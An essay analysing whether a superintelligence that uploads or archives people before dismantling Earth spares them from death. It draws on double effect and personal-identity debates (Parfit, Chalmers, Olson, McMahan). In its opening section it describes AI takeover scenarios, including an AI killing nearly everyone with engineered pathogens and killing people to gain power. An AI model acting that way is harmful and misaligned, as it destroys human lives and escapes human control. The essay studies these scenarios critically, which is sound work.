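# Uploading or archiving humans before a superintelligence repurposes Earth

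## The proposal and the moral terms used to judge it

Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, that decides to use the whole Earth. It might use the rock for building material, the oceans for cooling and the sunlight for power, and people could not survive this. In some versions, the AI first scans everyone's brain, then either stores the scans or runs them on computers as simulated people. This raises the question of whether the AI has spared those people from death or only changed how they die. If it has spared them something, a further question is whether that makes it acceptable to take the planet.

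Here, "repurposing Earth" means the AI using the planet's matter and energy, or the sunlight the planet depends on, in a way that ends human life there unless someone acts to prevent it. "Preservation" means the AI uploading or archiving people before it does this.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, narrates AI development up to an imagined takeover. In its grim variant, a robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean by 2030. For about three months the AI builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until they obstruct it too much. It then kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens, and robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". This is of limited use as a moral test case because the AI kills people deliberately, to get them out of the way, and scans them only afterwards.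 The case would be harder to judge if the AI aimed at nobody's death and first scanned people who would otherwise die as a by-product of its construction.

### Why using the planet would kill people

A superintelligence would not need to be hostile to humans to kill them. Nate Soares, a researcher who expects superintelligence to be lethal, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

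Some of the mechanisms would physically transform the Earth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities and rocket launchers, leaving little room for farmland. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that an AI could boil the oceans and dismantle the biosphere for energy and material. Other mechanisms wouldn't touch the planet. For example, if an AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

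None of this makes the deaths inevitable, so there is a moral choice to judge. *AI 2027* points out that an AI with a reason to leave the Earth alone could mine Mercury and the asteroids instead, and Redwood Research thinks an AI with cosmic ambitions would have to give up very little to spare people.

Redwood Research describes two other ways a takeover might kill people. The AI might kill them to win or keep power, or it might actively want them dead or altered beyond recognition. Those killings would be intentional, and scanning the victims would hardly excuse them. With industrial expansion, someone could at least try to argue that the deaths are a regrettable by-product and that preserving people makes up for them.

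### What preservation could mean

Chemical stasis is the least exotic form. The company Nectome offers to preserve people using aldehydes, chemicals that fix tissue in place. According to *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay whose author Nectome hired to write about its project, the preserved person can then be stored indefinitely at temperatures that occur naturally on Earth, such as those in Arctic permafrost. An AI that dismantled the planet would have to provide cold storage elsewhere. The original brain still exists, but it is inactive and nobody yet knows how to revive it.

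Unlike a preserved brain, a stored scan is a description of the brain, and the tissue may be gone. Both count as archives, meaning that nobody is running them and they have no experiences.

An upload is a running emulation built from a scan of a particular person's brain. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a perfect upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output behaviour of each neuron, and others do the same for any other brain components that matter. The emulation is connected to artificial eyes, ears and limbs in a physical or virtual environment. Its possibility depends on a computer being able to reproduce everything neurons do, which Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument.

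Chalmers calls scanning followed by later activation "delayed uploading", and the idea sets no limit on the delay, which may last years, millennia or longer. This makes an archive hard to assess, because one that someone will run next century can be bit-for-bit identical to one that nobody will ever run. The difference is whether the holder intends to run it and lasts long enough to do so. Chalmers also mentions reconstructive uploading, which rebuilds a mind from records instead of from a brain. It would be the only option for anyone the scanners didn't reach in time.

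The method of scanning matters too. Chalmers distinguishes three:

- **Destructive uploading.** In one version a machine freezes the brain and works through it layer by layer, recording the neurons and how they connect. A computer model then combines that record with a simulation of how neurons behave. The process destroys the brain. Chalmers reports a widespread view that this may be the first kind to become feasible.
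- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny devices enter a living brain, and each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, and eventually takes its place. The devices move on until they have replaced every neuron. It might take hours, or it might take years.
- **Non-destructive uploading.** The same devices could learn without replacing anything, or some very fine-grained form of brain imaging could do the job from outside. Chalmers saw no such imaging technology on the horizon when he wrote.

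Non-destructive scanning is much less clearly the humane method when the planet is about to be destroyed than it would be otherwise. The person gets up from the scanner unharmed, leaving a recording in storage and a living human being on a world with perhaps a few weeks left. Unless the AI also gives that human being somewhere to live, they still die, from the construction rather than the scan. That difference might matter a good deal to a philosopher asking who killed whom, but it's not obvious that it would matter to the person.

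Gradual uploading leaves no original behind, and there is no single moment at which anyone plainly dies. But the AI would have to work through some eight billion living brains neuron by neuron, and an AI in a hurry would have little reason to do so unless it cared about these differences.

### An AI that keeps people and an AI that cares about them

An AI could be indifferent to people and still want copies of them. In the 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares considers an AI that wants only paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal. Soares allows that it might save brain scans in case it later meets an alien civilisation willing to pay for them. If the aliens then gave the scanned people somewhere to live, they would deserve the credit for the rescue. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* suggests other motives: human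 brains hold information found nowhere else, an AI might be curious about its own history or about evolved creatures, and storage takes few resources.

These motives provide only limited support for preserving humans. Bostrom's version depends on human brains containing information relevant to the AI's goals. The AI would then have reason to make the scans only as good as its purposes require, and to stop once it had enough. The motive would not require it to run the scans, treat the resulting people well, ask anyone first, or keep the archive after its curiosity runs out.

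Suppose instead that the AI takes people's interests seriously but still concludes that it ought to have the planet, perhaps because it could build a civilisation there with far more minds living far better lives. It offers preservation as mitigation, as dam builders might rehouse a village before flooding the valley. This AI has reason to scan everyone carefully and give the uploads decent lives. Redwood Research describes an intermediate case, in which an AI has a very slight wish to keep people alive. It might destroy the biosphere but put people in a shelter or upload them, particularly if they would consent or would consent on reflection.

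If the scans and the later treatment were identical, people would fare the same under an indifferent AI as under one that cares, but the moral verdict on the AI's conduct could still differ. Moral reasons play no part in what the indifferent AI does, so it would be strange to ask whether its reasons were good enough. The doctrine of double effect addresses agents that consider what they are morally permitted to do, as the caring AI does.

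### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the view that a harm one may not cause as a means may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker provided the aim is to save one's own life and the force is not excessive. In the form that Joseph Mangan gave it in 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets all four of these conditions:

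1. The act is in itself good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The last of these, the proportionality condition, requires that the good be weighty enough to justify the harm. The requirement about means concerns causes, so a harm may come years before the good it accompanies, as long as the good doesn't come about through the harm.

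The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the minimisation condition, which requires the agent to try to reduce the foreseen harm and to consider less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that an agent who causes harm as a side effect must be willing to run extra risks, or to give up part of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

The usual illustration compares a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, with a terror bomber, who attacks civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the tactical bomber may act, even if the two are equally certain to kill the same number of people. The target must still be important enough to justify the deaths, and on Walzer's view the crew might have to fly lower, at greater risk to themselves, if that would spare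 some of the civilians.

The doctrine of double effect doesn't permit a harm merely because it is foreseen but not intended, though people often think it does. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor aims only to relieve the pain. Versions of the doctrine also differ in strictness. Traditional Catholic uses absolutely forbid killing the innocent as a means, whereas a secular version might require only a stronger justification for such killing than for causing the same harm as a side effect.

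If an AI wants the planet for good ends, preserving people bears on several of these conditions. If preservation saves part of what people would otherwise lose, the good has less harm to outweigh. It also looks like an effort to minimise harm, though an obvious reply is that building elsewhere would reduce the harm much more, and that this is exactly the sort of burden Walzer had in mind. A destructive scan is also hard to describe as a side effect, because the AI does it to people on purpose.

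### Rights, and what makes one future better than another

The proportionality condition requires the agent to weigh a good against a harm but does not specify how. Two views of value would lead to very different ways of weighing them. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people.

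Suppose, for illustration, that eight billion people each have forty good years left, or 320 billion in total, and that the repurposed planet would support a trillion new minds for a thousand good years each. The new minds would have a quadrillion good years, about three thousand times as many. On the total view, the loss of the present population is tiny compared with that gain, and preserving them adds only as much value as creating eight billion other equally happy minds. On the usual person-affecting view, the new minds gain nothing by coming into existence, since they would not otherwise have been around to miss it. The losses of people now alive therefore matter most, and preservation matters only to the extent that the upload is the same person who would otherwise have died.

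A right against being killed is a claim that each person holds against everyone else. Others owe that person a duty not to kill them, so killing someone wrongs that person even if it makes the world better overall. Most people who believe in such rights think that benefits to strangers do not normally override them, though some make an exception for preventing a catastrophe. A person can waive the right, and might forfeit it by attacking someone, but does not do either merely by living on a planet that an AI could use.

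The AI's offer raises three questions. The first is whether it is death. For a running upload, this depends on whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the person who went into the scanner. With destructive uploading, as Chalmers puts it, the disagreement is "literally a life-or-death question". An archive is a harder case because nobody in it is conscious. The second question is whether the offer is proportionate, which depends on how much preservation saves, what the planet will be used for, and what the AI would have given up by leaving people where they were. The third is whether it respects people's rights, which it may not do even if they survive. If the dam builders move the villagers in their sleep without asking, the villagers all wake up alive in new houses, but they still have a complaint.

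## The case that a faithful upload spares people from death

Suppose the AI destroys a schoolteacher's brain by scanning it and starts her upload an hour later. The upload remembers that morning's lessons, worries about the same sick brother and still means to finish the marking. On the optimistic view of uploading, she has survived, because survival requires only that her mental life continue, and it has. Whether the upload is conscious is a separate question. For now, assume that it is, and that the scan missed nothing important.

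### Survival as psychological continuity

The idea comes from John Locke, who thought in the seventeenth century that a person extends as far back as their memory does. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that this can't be right as it stands, because people forget things they did, as Parfit forgot putting on a shirt that morning. The fix is to use a chain of memories. The teacher may remember nothing of her sixth birthday, but today she remembers some of yesterday, yesterday she remembered some of the day before, and so on back to that birthday.

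An intention is also linked to the later act that carries it out, and a belief, desire or character trait links one day to the next by persisting. Parfit calls these direct links psychological connectedness. Connectedness is strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many links as in nearly every actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The theory needs these chains because identity is transitive. If the teacher is the same person as a certain student, and that student is the same person as a certain six-year-old, then the teacher is that six-year-old. Connectedness can fade to almost nothing over forty years, but the overlapping chains still preserve continuity.

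On this theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched, meaning that nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way. Branching becomes a problem when a scan leaves the original alive. With a destructive scan, the dispute is about the cause. A narrow version of the theory requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so the teacher's upload doesn't qualify. A wide version allows any reliable cause, and the upload has one, since it remembers those lessons only because she taught them and would have remembered different ones if she had taught something else.

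The philosopher Eric Olson, a critic of uploading, describes the optimist's reasoning in much the same way: her mental states would produce the upload's, just as her mental states yesterday produced the ones she has today. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that someone mortally wounded in a car crash should choose an upload over a dangerous transplant of their own brain into a new body, a choice that would be a terrible mistake on the narrow version.

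Bishop Butler objected that the theory is circular, because people can remember only their own experiences, so memory already presupposes the identity it should explain. Parfit answers with a broader notion, quasi-memory, which requires only that someone had the experience and that the apparent memory depends on it in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, and Paul confirms that he saw it. A few such memories don't turn Jane into Paul, but the teacher's upload would have practically all of the teacher's memories, along with her character and plans. The optimist can say this without first assuming whose memories they are.

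### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Parfit argues that psychological continuity without its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, might be just as good as remaining the same person, even if identity requires the same brain. He compares it to an artificial eye that sends the optic nerve the signals a natural eye would send. Its owner knows what is in front of them and enjoys the view, so what they have is just as good as seeing, even if seeing strictly requires the normal cause.

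The analogy rests on Parfit's view that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no soul or other separate self in addition. Similarly, if a club stops meeting and some former members start a club with the same name and rules years later, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even for someone who knows all the facts about who met, when, and under what rules.

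Most people feel that their own survival can't be like that. To challenge this feeling, Parfit imagines surgeons replacing some of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a new fondness for acting. If they replace all of them, the person who wakes up is a replica of Garbo at thirty, and Parfit is gone. Either a handful of cells somewhere between these extremes makes the difference between life and death, though no experiment could ever find where, or there is a range of cases in which "will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit accepts the second option. If the question can have no answer even when we know all the other facts, identity isn't the deep extra fact it seemed to be.

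A person who divides raises the same problem for identity. If each half of a brain were put in a different body and both patients woke up, they couldn't both be the original, since they are two people. Yet each would be related to the original in the way that ordinary survival involves. In an exchange with the philosopher David Lewis, Parfit concluded that if this relation contains all that matters and isn't identity, then identity isn't what matters. On his view, what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, with any cause. Destruction followed by replication would then be "about as good as ordinary survival", and Parfit (1987) held that this is so even for someone who meets their replica before dying. Those replicas are biological, so applying his conclusion to uploads requires assuming that uploads are conscious.

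A sceptic may say that I would still be missing. Gäb (2023) presses this objection in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, arguing that what matters to me is that I will still be there. Parfit would reply that this wish makes sense only if there is a further self to go missing. But that reply might also undermine our concern for ordinary survival. In *The Singularity*, a response to critics, Chalmers suspects that once people give up belief in deep facts about survival, they lose any special reason to care about their own futures, uploaded or not, though he finds that concern impossible to abandon. On this extreme view, an upload is as good as ordinary survival partly because ordinary survival is less than people took it to be, which is little comfort to the teacher.

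### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement needs less of this theory. Suppose that each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After a hundred months no tissue is left. Chalmers argues:

1. At every stage, Dave after the next replacement is the same person as Dave before it.
2. If that is true at every stage, then the fully silicon Dave is the original Dave.
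3. So the fully silicon Dave is the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. Anyone who resists the argument must therefore say at which step Dave stops existing. If replacing a particular 1% kills him, the same question applies to smaller pieces of that 1%. Eventually the objector has to claim that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, in which case the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

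The natural reply is that Dave's survival comes in degrees, so he dies a little each month. That is coherent, and Parfit's operations with Garbo's cells make it less strange than it sounds. Chalmers objects that there is no evident reason to say Dave dies slowly instead of living through the change, and that by the same reasoning the ordinary turnover of matter would kill everyone. According to *You Survive Teletransportation*, the body replaces its water every few weeks and probably virtually all its atoms every few years. Turnover is a good objection to the view that survival requires the same atoms, but a weaker one to the view that it requires living tissue, which ordinary turnover maintains and Dave's surgeons remove.

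Chalmers then considers a faster replacement, which takes hours while Dave stays awake. Replacing one neuron won't interrupt his consciousness, so he has a single continuous stream of consciousness throughout the operation, and Chalmers argues that the original person survives where there is such a stream. Minutes seem no different in principle from hours. If the operation takes seconds, each step replaces a large part of the brain, and the case for an unbroken stream is weaker. Still, if Dave can survive a replacement that takes minutes, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes seconds or happens all at once. Chalmers considers that last step plausible but far from certain. Although he is inclined to optimism, he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload.

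Parfit has a companion argument that varies how much of a person is replaced rather than how quickly. Surgeons replace 1% of someone's cells with exact duplicates in one operation, 50% in another and 99% in a third. In the last case, they destroy the whole body and build a new one. Every patient wakes up with the same memories and character. Anyone who thinks identity is all-or-nothing must either identify a critical percentage beyond which the person doesn't survive or accept that the person survives every operation. Parfit reports that most people find the second option less implausible.

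### Whether speed makes a difference

In *Metaphysics of Uploading*, the philosophers Schneider and Corabi doubt that people can survive uploading. An instant upload could take someone from Australia to the United States without their passing through anywhere in between, and Schneider and Corabi hold that objects don't move like that. They think gradual uploading has the same problem at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the emulation comes into being.

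Chalmers replies that some objects do move like that. Yale moved to New Haven in the eighteenth century, and if a decree had made the move official, the university would have changed location without crossing the space in between. A database can do the same. Schneider and Corabi mean their argument to work even if people are wholly material, and on that view people aren't fundamental, so they can't reject the comparison by saying that people are more fundamental than universities. Chalmers says gradual uploading contains no such moment of birth, because a working system exists throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on until no biological part remains.

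Schneider and Corabi also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, it could preserve the same stream in two places. Chalmers answers that the new parts have to work with what remains of the brain. A backup that doesn't affect the brain isn't part of the system, and two sets of circuits that both drive the brain belong to one system. If the two sets later separated, one person would have divided, which is puzzling even when no computers are involved.

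I think this is a good defence of gradual uploading, but it doesn't carry over to a destructive scan. It works because a functioning brain, or something doing a brain's job, exists at every moment, whereas in the teacher's case nothing of the kind exists for an hour. Weber bases a position on that difference in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. On this account, ordinary things persist because their earlier states cause their later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A car remains the same car if a garage replaces its parts over the years, but not if the mechanics discard every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones.

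Weber's explanation is that new parts need time to become part of the thing. Suppose an object has a hundred parts, and a replacement counts as an old part after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, then after ten units 97 of the hundred are old parts, and they mostly cause the object's next state. At five changes per unit, 85 are old parts, and at ten, 70 are. If all hundred change at once, none are. Slow replacement can therefore turn a brain into a silicon one while keeping it the same brain, but replacing every part at once, or scanning the brain and building a new one, ends that brain and starts another. If survival requires the same mental hardware, the teacher needed slow replacement to survive.

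Optimists can object to Weber's argument in two ways. The first objection comes from Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whom Weber is answering. They imagine replacing a thousand neurons a second, which would take about a thousand days, and then raising the rate until all the neurons are replaced at once. They see no rate at which survival could plausibly stop. Weber accepts that the boundary may be vague, as it is for trees and cars, and I think that is a fair answer. The second objection is to the requirement that the hardware stay the same. Weber takes this requirement from the narrow psychological theory and some biological ones, so someone who believes the wide theory has no reason to accept it. Parfit could accept it and say that the teacher has lost her hardware but kept what mattered. The case for a destructive scan therefore has to rest on the wide theory or on Parfit's view, because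 the argument from gradual replacement isn't enough to support it.

The hour's gap is less worrying in itself. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, challenges the claim that a break in the stream of consciousness leaves a replacement in the original's place. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, describes surgeons who propose to cool a patient to 10°C and stop the blood flow for an hour while they repair an aneurysm. If the same person wakes up afterwards, an hour without consciousness isn't enough to end a person's existence, although this patient, unlike an upload, still has the same brain.

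### Whether the emulation would be conscious

An upload that talks like the teacher but feels nothing would not spare the teacher from death. Some philosophers think that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, partly because nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, so not knowing how silicon could do it is no reason to rule it out.

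The main argument comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon duplicate of someone's neural organisation has no experience. He then imagines turning the person into the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that has the same inputs and outputs. On that assumption, the person's consciousness must disappear during the replacement, even though their behaviour never changes.

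Suppose a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips, and conscious experience is lost along the way. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could eliminate a full visual field, and an experimenter could switch the field on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. No known law of nature has jumps like that. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might praise the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe would reason perfectly well but be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds that hard to believe of a rational, conscious being, so he concludes that the experience probably never fades and the silicon duplicate is conscious.

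In John Searle's version of the fading, you realise that you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce the panic, because the surviving neurons are doing exactly what they always did and the panic presumably isn't in the chips. Some real patients do deny that they are blind, but illness has damaged the way they form beliefs, whereas Joe's reasoning is intact.

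To show that the duplicate's experiences would also be the same in kind, Chalmers imagines a switch between a neural circuit in someone's brain and its silicon twin. If the two produced different colour experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, without the person noticing. Chalmers thinks this is absurd. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees, because introspection might miss the change. His objection also has some force against the case of Joe. The set-up guarantees that the subject's judgements stay the same whatever happens to the experience, so we should expect the subject not to notice a change. Chalmers's argument is therefore only about plausibility, as he himself says.

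The principle also leaves open which systems can have the right organisation. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that it could hold even if only systems made of neurons and the like can be conscious, because natural law might prevent other materials from reproducing the organisation. An upload also goes a step beyond chips in a skull because it is software, and a simulated brain might no more be conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Chalmers answers that a simulated computer is a computer, and that if consciousness depends on organisation, it is like computing in this respect and unlike wetness.

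### Relocation, and what it would take

If the wide theory is right and the upload is conscious, scanning the teacher is closer to forcibly relocating her than to killing her. Like the villagers moved for the dam, she has a complaint, but she has survived to make it, and she can still live elsewhere the years she would have lived on Earth. The comparison also holds on Parfit's view, but for a different reason. She may have died, or there may be no true answer to whether she did, but she has kept about as much as she would have by living through the night. An AI that took the remaining doubts seriously would still have reason to replace her neurons gradually if it could, since Chalmers considers that method the safest.

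All of this depends on how accurate the upload is. Chalmers asks only that it reproduce the brain's essential workings to within something like ordinary background fluctuation. But neurons adapt, so the upload has to reproduce how they change as well as their state on the day of the scan. An AI that wanted information about human history might capture the teacher's knowledge of French and leave out her attachment to her brother. On the psychological theory, she could survive a small loss of that kind, as she could a small brain injury, but if the loss were large enough, the upload would be somebody else, or nobody in particular.

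The case also depends on whether uploads are conscious, which the AI couldn't determine by asking them. An upload with the right organisation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because that organisation determines what it says, just as it does when Joe praises the uniforms. If the biological theorists are right, the AI could run eight billion uploads that sounded contented while no conscious person remained on the planet.

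Finally, someone has to run the scan. Chalmers compares the revival of a preserved brain to waking from a long coma, and an optimist can say the same of an upload that starts after a thousand years in storage. But the comparison holds only if the upload is eventually run. Until then, the teacher isn't worrying about her brother or doing her marking, and if the AI runs her for a week and then stops for good, she gets only that week.

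## The case that destructive scanning kills people and leaves copies

Suppose the AI has a scanner that can read the schoolteacher's brain without damaging it. After the scan, she walks home to her marking. That evening, a computer starts running her upload, which remembers the same lessons and also means to do the marking. If her brother had to choose which one was his sister, he would surely choose the woman who walked home. Now suppose the scanner destroys her brain as it reads, but the computer receives the same file and runs the same upload. If the upload wasn't the teacher in the first case, it is hard to see how killing the teacher could turn it into her.

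### When the original walks away

Chalmers sets out this argument using Dave, the man whose brain surgeons replaced piece by piece. This time a non-destructive scan leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave:

1. After a non-destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after a non-destructive scan, he is not Dave after a destructive one.
3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

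The first premise fits how people would probably treat the pair. DigiDave may have some rights, but BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and the natural explanation is that BioDave is Dave. Chalmers makes a similar point without computers. If Dave had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but killing Dave and sparing the twin would still kill Dave, though the twin's survival might console him a little. So the right organisation isn't enough to make an upload Dave, even if it is enough to make the upload conscious.

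An optimist could deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave too. But BioDave has at least as good a claim, and if both are Dave, they are the same person, even though by evening one is eating dinner and the other is exploring a simulation. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre gives another reason to reject this view: if several copies were all the same person as the original, one couldn't die while the others lived on.

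Denying the second premise is more promising. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. BioDave is the closest continuer if he is alive; otherwise, DigiDave is. The non-branching version of the psychological theory also makes the answer depend on how many candidates there are. The drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else.

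In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson shows how serious that drawback is by imagining that the same scan goes to two computers. Neither upload has a better claim to be the original person, so on the non-branching theory neither is. She survives if there is one upload but dies if there are two, even though the second has no effect on the first. The only explanation offered is that otherwise one thing would be two things, and Olson doubts that the laws of logic alone can kill anybody. An AI that took any care of its archive would keep backups, so on this theory the teacher could fail to survive because somebody started one by mistake.

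The theory also has trouble with the gentle scanner, which leaves the brain intact. The woman walking home and the upload are both psychologically continuous with the teacher, so the theory implies that neither is her and that she died during a procedure that felt like an MRI scan. Olson points out that Martians might be scanning any of us now, in which case we could cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing. Defenders can add that if someone still has the original brain, that person is the teacher. But then they have to explain why the brain decides who she is in this case when, on their own view, she can survive a destructive scan without it.

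In another of Olson's cases, two societies own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein the ordeal, while the Austrian society wants the man himself back. Both would have to load the same information into the same sort of computer, and neither could do anything to determine whether it got the man or a replica. If that is right, an AI that wanted to rescue the teacher could do only what it would do to make someone exactly like her.

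A determined optimist can accept this and say that rescuing a person involves nothing more. Olson himself thinks these puzzles are only symptoms. They affect *Star Trek* teleportation just as badly, and gradual replacement largely avoids them. To find a deeper reason to think that the teacher dies, we need an account of what she is.

### People as living organisms

According to animalism, the teacher is an animal. Olson's evidence is that when people look in the mirror, they see a living organism with their size, weight and temperature. An organism can replace all its matter over the years, but Olson argues that no material thing can survive losing all its matter at once. If you telegraphed a description of your dog, somebody at the other end might build a very similar dog, but your dog would still be with you. A scan likewise leaves the teacher's organism where it was, whether unharmed,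 injured or in pieces. The computer can't be that organism, because the computer was never an embryo.

This explains the case of the gentle scanner. The woman walking home is the teacher because she is the animal that lay down, and what happens to that animal afterwards can't affect whether the upload is the teacher.

The usual objection to animalism is that it seems a person could survive as just a brain. If surgeons kept the teacher's brain working normally while destroying the rest of her body, her mental life would continue, and Weber finds it hard to deny that she would too. Some biological theorists reply that the organism itself survives as long as its brain does. Olson's case against uploading doesn't depend on that dispute, because a brain is also a material thing, and the scanner records or destroys it but doesn't move it into the computer.

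Optimists therefore need to say that people are something else. Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil sometimes describe a person as a pattern. Two computers could then hold the same person, as two books can contain the same novel. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading requires a view like this, because it is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, while the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is concrete. Olson objects that patterns don't change. If somebody moves the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the chairs are no longer in the square pattern, but that pattern hasn't become round. The teacher does change, since she falls asleep and wakes up. She may be an instance of a pattern, as every rock is, but that doesn't explain how she could get into a computer.

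Another possibility is that the organism constitutes her as a lump of clay constitutes a statue, and perhaps computer hardware could constitute her later. Olson objects that this asserts that a material person can survive the loss of all her matter without explaining how. That seems right, but a similar objection applies to Olson. His main support for material continuity is that it holds for stones, shoes and dogs, which won't persuade someone who thinks people are an exception. Animalism still gives the pessimist a simple account of why the scanner kills, one that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

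Weber notes that on animalism's standard biological view, a person can survive gradual replacement because the surgeons change only the brain and leave the rest of the organism alive. But the teacher, now with a silicon brain, would still be a living body on a planet that the AI is about to dismantle.

### The embodied mind

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) argues that each of us is an embodied mind. On this account, a person continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain survives, in working order, to be capable of supporting consciousness. The rest of the body is replaceable. The account therefore agrees with the common judgement that a person whose brain is transplanted goes with the brain, but it still counts against uploading, because destructive scanning destroys the brain.

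McMahan also thinks this relation is the basis of rational concern for one's own future. Parfit could agree with Olson that the upload is a different being but reply that this doesn't matter. If McMahan is right, it does matter, because the teacher has no rational basis for caring about the upload's future in the way she cares about her own.

The main evidence comes from dementia. Suppose a man in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease learns that he will be in severe pain years later, when the disease has destroyed his memories and most of his character. He has every reason to dread that pain as his own. If self-concern depended on psychological continuity, he should dread the pain less the weaker his psychological links to that later stage of his life, and with few enough links it should worry him no more than a stranger's pain. McMahan concludes that self-concern depends on the brain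 continuing to exist. Memory and character affect how strong a stake someone has in a later life, but without a continuing brain they have no such stake at all. The upload has all the teacher's memories but none of her brain, so she has no more of this kind of interest in its future than in the future of a very similar stranger.

Parfit's artificial eye challenges this. If the brain matters only because it carries a mental life, anything else that carried that life should do just as well. The dementia case is a good but partial answer, because the man's brain seems to matter even when it carries very little of his old mental life. But he also keeps a capacity for consciousness, and someone might think that the capacity matters and the tissue doesn't. Ordinary life never separates the two, so we can't easily tell from our reactions to ordinary cases which one we are responding to. McMahan's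 view isn't unusual, though. Weber suggests that if any theory of personal identity deserves to be called standard, it is a mental theory that requires the same brain to continue.

### The hour between the scan and the upload

According to Olson, Schneider and Corabi object that the uploading process would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things can't have such gaps. In the teacher's case, the gap is an hour in which there is no working brain and no upload, only a file. If she is in the file during that hour, she is something like the pattern that Olson thinks nobody could be. Otherwise, she has to stop existing at ten o'clock and start again at eleven.

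A change of place is less troubling. The upload might start running light-years from where the brain was, but Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that distance makes no difference. As Weber reconstructs their reasoning, even an artificial neuron that replaces a natural one must sit a few microns from the old one's position. If that small displacement is harmless, it would be strange for displacement to become fatal beyond some particular distance, say 93.264 centimetres.

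Gaps in time are harder to assess. A watch in pieces on a repairer's bench has arguably stopped existing, and we get the same watch back when the repairer reassembles it. But the repairer uses the same pieces, while the upload contains none of the teacher's. Olson can't follow Schneider and Corabi's argument that material things never have gaps, and suspects that any real obstacle comes from the immanent causation that Weber also requires. Food and medicine can help keep an organism going, but outside help can't be all that keeps it going, and in the teacher's case nearly everything depends on the scanner and the computer. The gap therefore adds little to the argument for someone who doesn't already accept that immanent causation is required.

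### Two people all along

David Lewis explained how a person could divide without contradiction. He held that a person is a series of stages spread out through time, and that two people can share some stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If the gentle scanner leaves a woman and an upload, then on this view there were two people in the classroom that morning, sharing one body and one set of thoughts. One walked home and the other woke up in the computer. If a destructive scan produces a single upload, there was only ever one person, and she survived.

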